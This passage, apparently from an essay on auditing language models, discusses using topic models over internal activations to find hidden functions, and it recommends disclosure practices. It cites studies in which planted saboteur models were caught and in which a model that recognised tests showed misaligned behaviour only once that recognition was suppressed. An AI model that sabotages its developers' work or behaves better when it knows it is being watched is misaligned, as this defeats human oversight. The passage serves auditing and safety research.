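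Other tests have relied less on explaining internals. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025), a red-teaming agent held hundreds of conversations with test models and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated agent examined five models. They identified all three that sabotaged Anthropic's work and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. But the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, and five models is a small test.

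Two successful uses of model internals in real audits each addressed a narrow question. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests. The model was good at recognising tests, so researchers weakened its internal representation of being tested. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour then rose from 0% to about 8%.

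In the other case, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Descriptions of the model's activations suggested that it represented the user as a non-native English speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues followed this lead and confirmed it in the training data, where they found faulty examples with prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language.

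Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026) explains that the team now concentrates more on work likely to help with safety within 18 months. The team uses tools that turn internal activity into text as a basis for monitoring, but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. If tools that a leading laboratory developed for this purpose and uses in practice are not reliable enough, an auditor should not rest a safety claim on LDA, which nobody seems to have tried in such an audit.

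### Three defensible uses

An auditor can use topics without claiming that they are functional units, as long as something else checks the results.

An auditor can use a topic model to choose which neurons to inspect. Even a few layers of a small model contain tens of thousands of neurons, too many to examine one by one. Fifty topics with 20 distinctive neurons each would cut the list to at most 1,000, and each topic would come with prompts to read. The auditor should look at topics that are hard to name as well as those that sound suspicious.

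A shortlist can also distract an auditor. In *AuditBench*, agents that read summaries of earlier conversations questioned the model about a third as often as agents without summaries, and half of the agents with summaries used their questions to pursue ideas from them. To test whether topics help more than they distract, researchers could give the same agents a list of topics for each *AuditBench* model and see whether the success rate rises above 35.5%.

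An auditor can use LDA to compare a model before and after further training. The neurons keep their positions, so both versions share a vocabulary. The auditor can feed the same texts to both, put all the traces in one table and run LDA once, which avoids having to match topics between runs. If a topic's average share rises from 2% in the old version to 9% in the new one, the auditor can read the texts where it rose most.

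Some evidence suggests that such comparisons work. *AuditBench* describes a study by Minder and colleagues (2025) in which an AI agent compared a model's activations from before and after further training. The agent identified the subject of the training much more accurately than agents that could only question the model. But the training in that study was narrow, and broader training may leave a less obvious difference. A neuron's effect on the output can also change while the neuron stays active on the same texts, and the counts would then stay the same.

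The auditor should also record traces from both versions while the models write their own answers, because a function that affects only what the new version writes may not run when that version reads text from another source.

If someone has already noticed an unwanted behaviour, an auditor can use Delta-LDA to compare runs that show it with runs that don't, and look for topics specific to the first group. The comparison works best when the runs differ in as little else as possible. A language model often gives different answers to the same prompt, so an auditor studying the switch to Russian could sample many answers to each prompt and compare the Russian ones with the English ones. The subject would then be the same in both groups.

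Even so, most of the difference might come from writing in Russian rather than from the decision to switch. Recording only the tokens before the first Russian word would help separate the two effects.

### What to disclose

Someone reading an audit needs to know how the auditor made the topics, because each choice can change them. This invented example shows what an auditor should report:

| Item | Example |
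|---|---|
| Inputs | 300,000 customer prompts from May, in English only, plus 20,000 that the model generated |
| Components and documents | Latents from one layer; each document is a prompt and its full answer |
| Activity rule | A latent counts once on each token where it exceeds its own 80th percentile |
| Filtered components | 212 latents active in over 90% of documents, making up 31% of all occurrences; full list attached |
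| Model settings | K = 60, chosen for stability from four values; α estimated from the data; β = 0.01 |
| Seeds | Ten random starts, all listed; the SAE's own seed fixed |
| Stability | 41 topics came back in at least nine starts; 23 of them also appeared with prompts from another source |
| Names | Proposed by a language model from ten descriptions per topic and checked by two people; eight topics left unnamed |
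| Interventions | 12 topics tested against criteria set in advance; five passed; all 12 results attached |

This auditor could describe five of the 60 topics as serving the functions tested. The other 55, including the seven that failed, are only patterns of activity as far as the audit shows. The auditor could not claim that the model has five functions, or that it has 60.

The entry for inputs also shows gaps in the audit, which covers no other language and would not reveal a function that only a particular customer triggers. The auditor should list such gaps and include the failed tests, since a reader who sees only the five successes can't tell whether the auditor tested 12 topics or 1,000.

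All of this requires access to the system's internals. The auditor must read activations or the router's choices to record traces, and change them to run interventions. Anyone can do this with a model whose weights are public, but an outside auditor who can only send prompts to a closed model and read its answers would need the developer's cooperation.

If a developer supplied traces without giving access to the model, an outsider could repeat the topic analysis but could not test whether the topics matter or record traces on inputs the developer had left out. Internal access may become more important as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning, so an auditor can learn less from the text alone.
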